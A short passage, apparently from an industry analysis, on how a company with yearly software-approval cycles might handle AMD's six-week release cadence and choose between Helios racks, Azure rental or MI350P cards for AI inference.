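The six-week release schedule doesn't suit a company that approves major software changes once a year. By its next review, the company would be eight or nine versions behind. It should ask how long AMD and the application vendor will supply security fixes for its installed version, then test one of those fixes, including how to remove it.

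Most of these companies don't need to own a Helios rack. TBR notes that Microsoft's Azure can offer Helios to businesses that couldn't deploy it themselves. AMD also announced the MI350P, a card that adds inference capacity to ordinary air-cooled servers. It belongs to the MI350 generation, whose software is more mature than the MI455X's. A company with a certified application and modest needs could start with a few of these cards or rent by the hour, and avoid the early faults of Helios, which buyers with their own kernel engineers are better able to handle.
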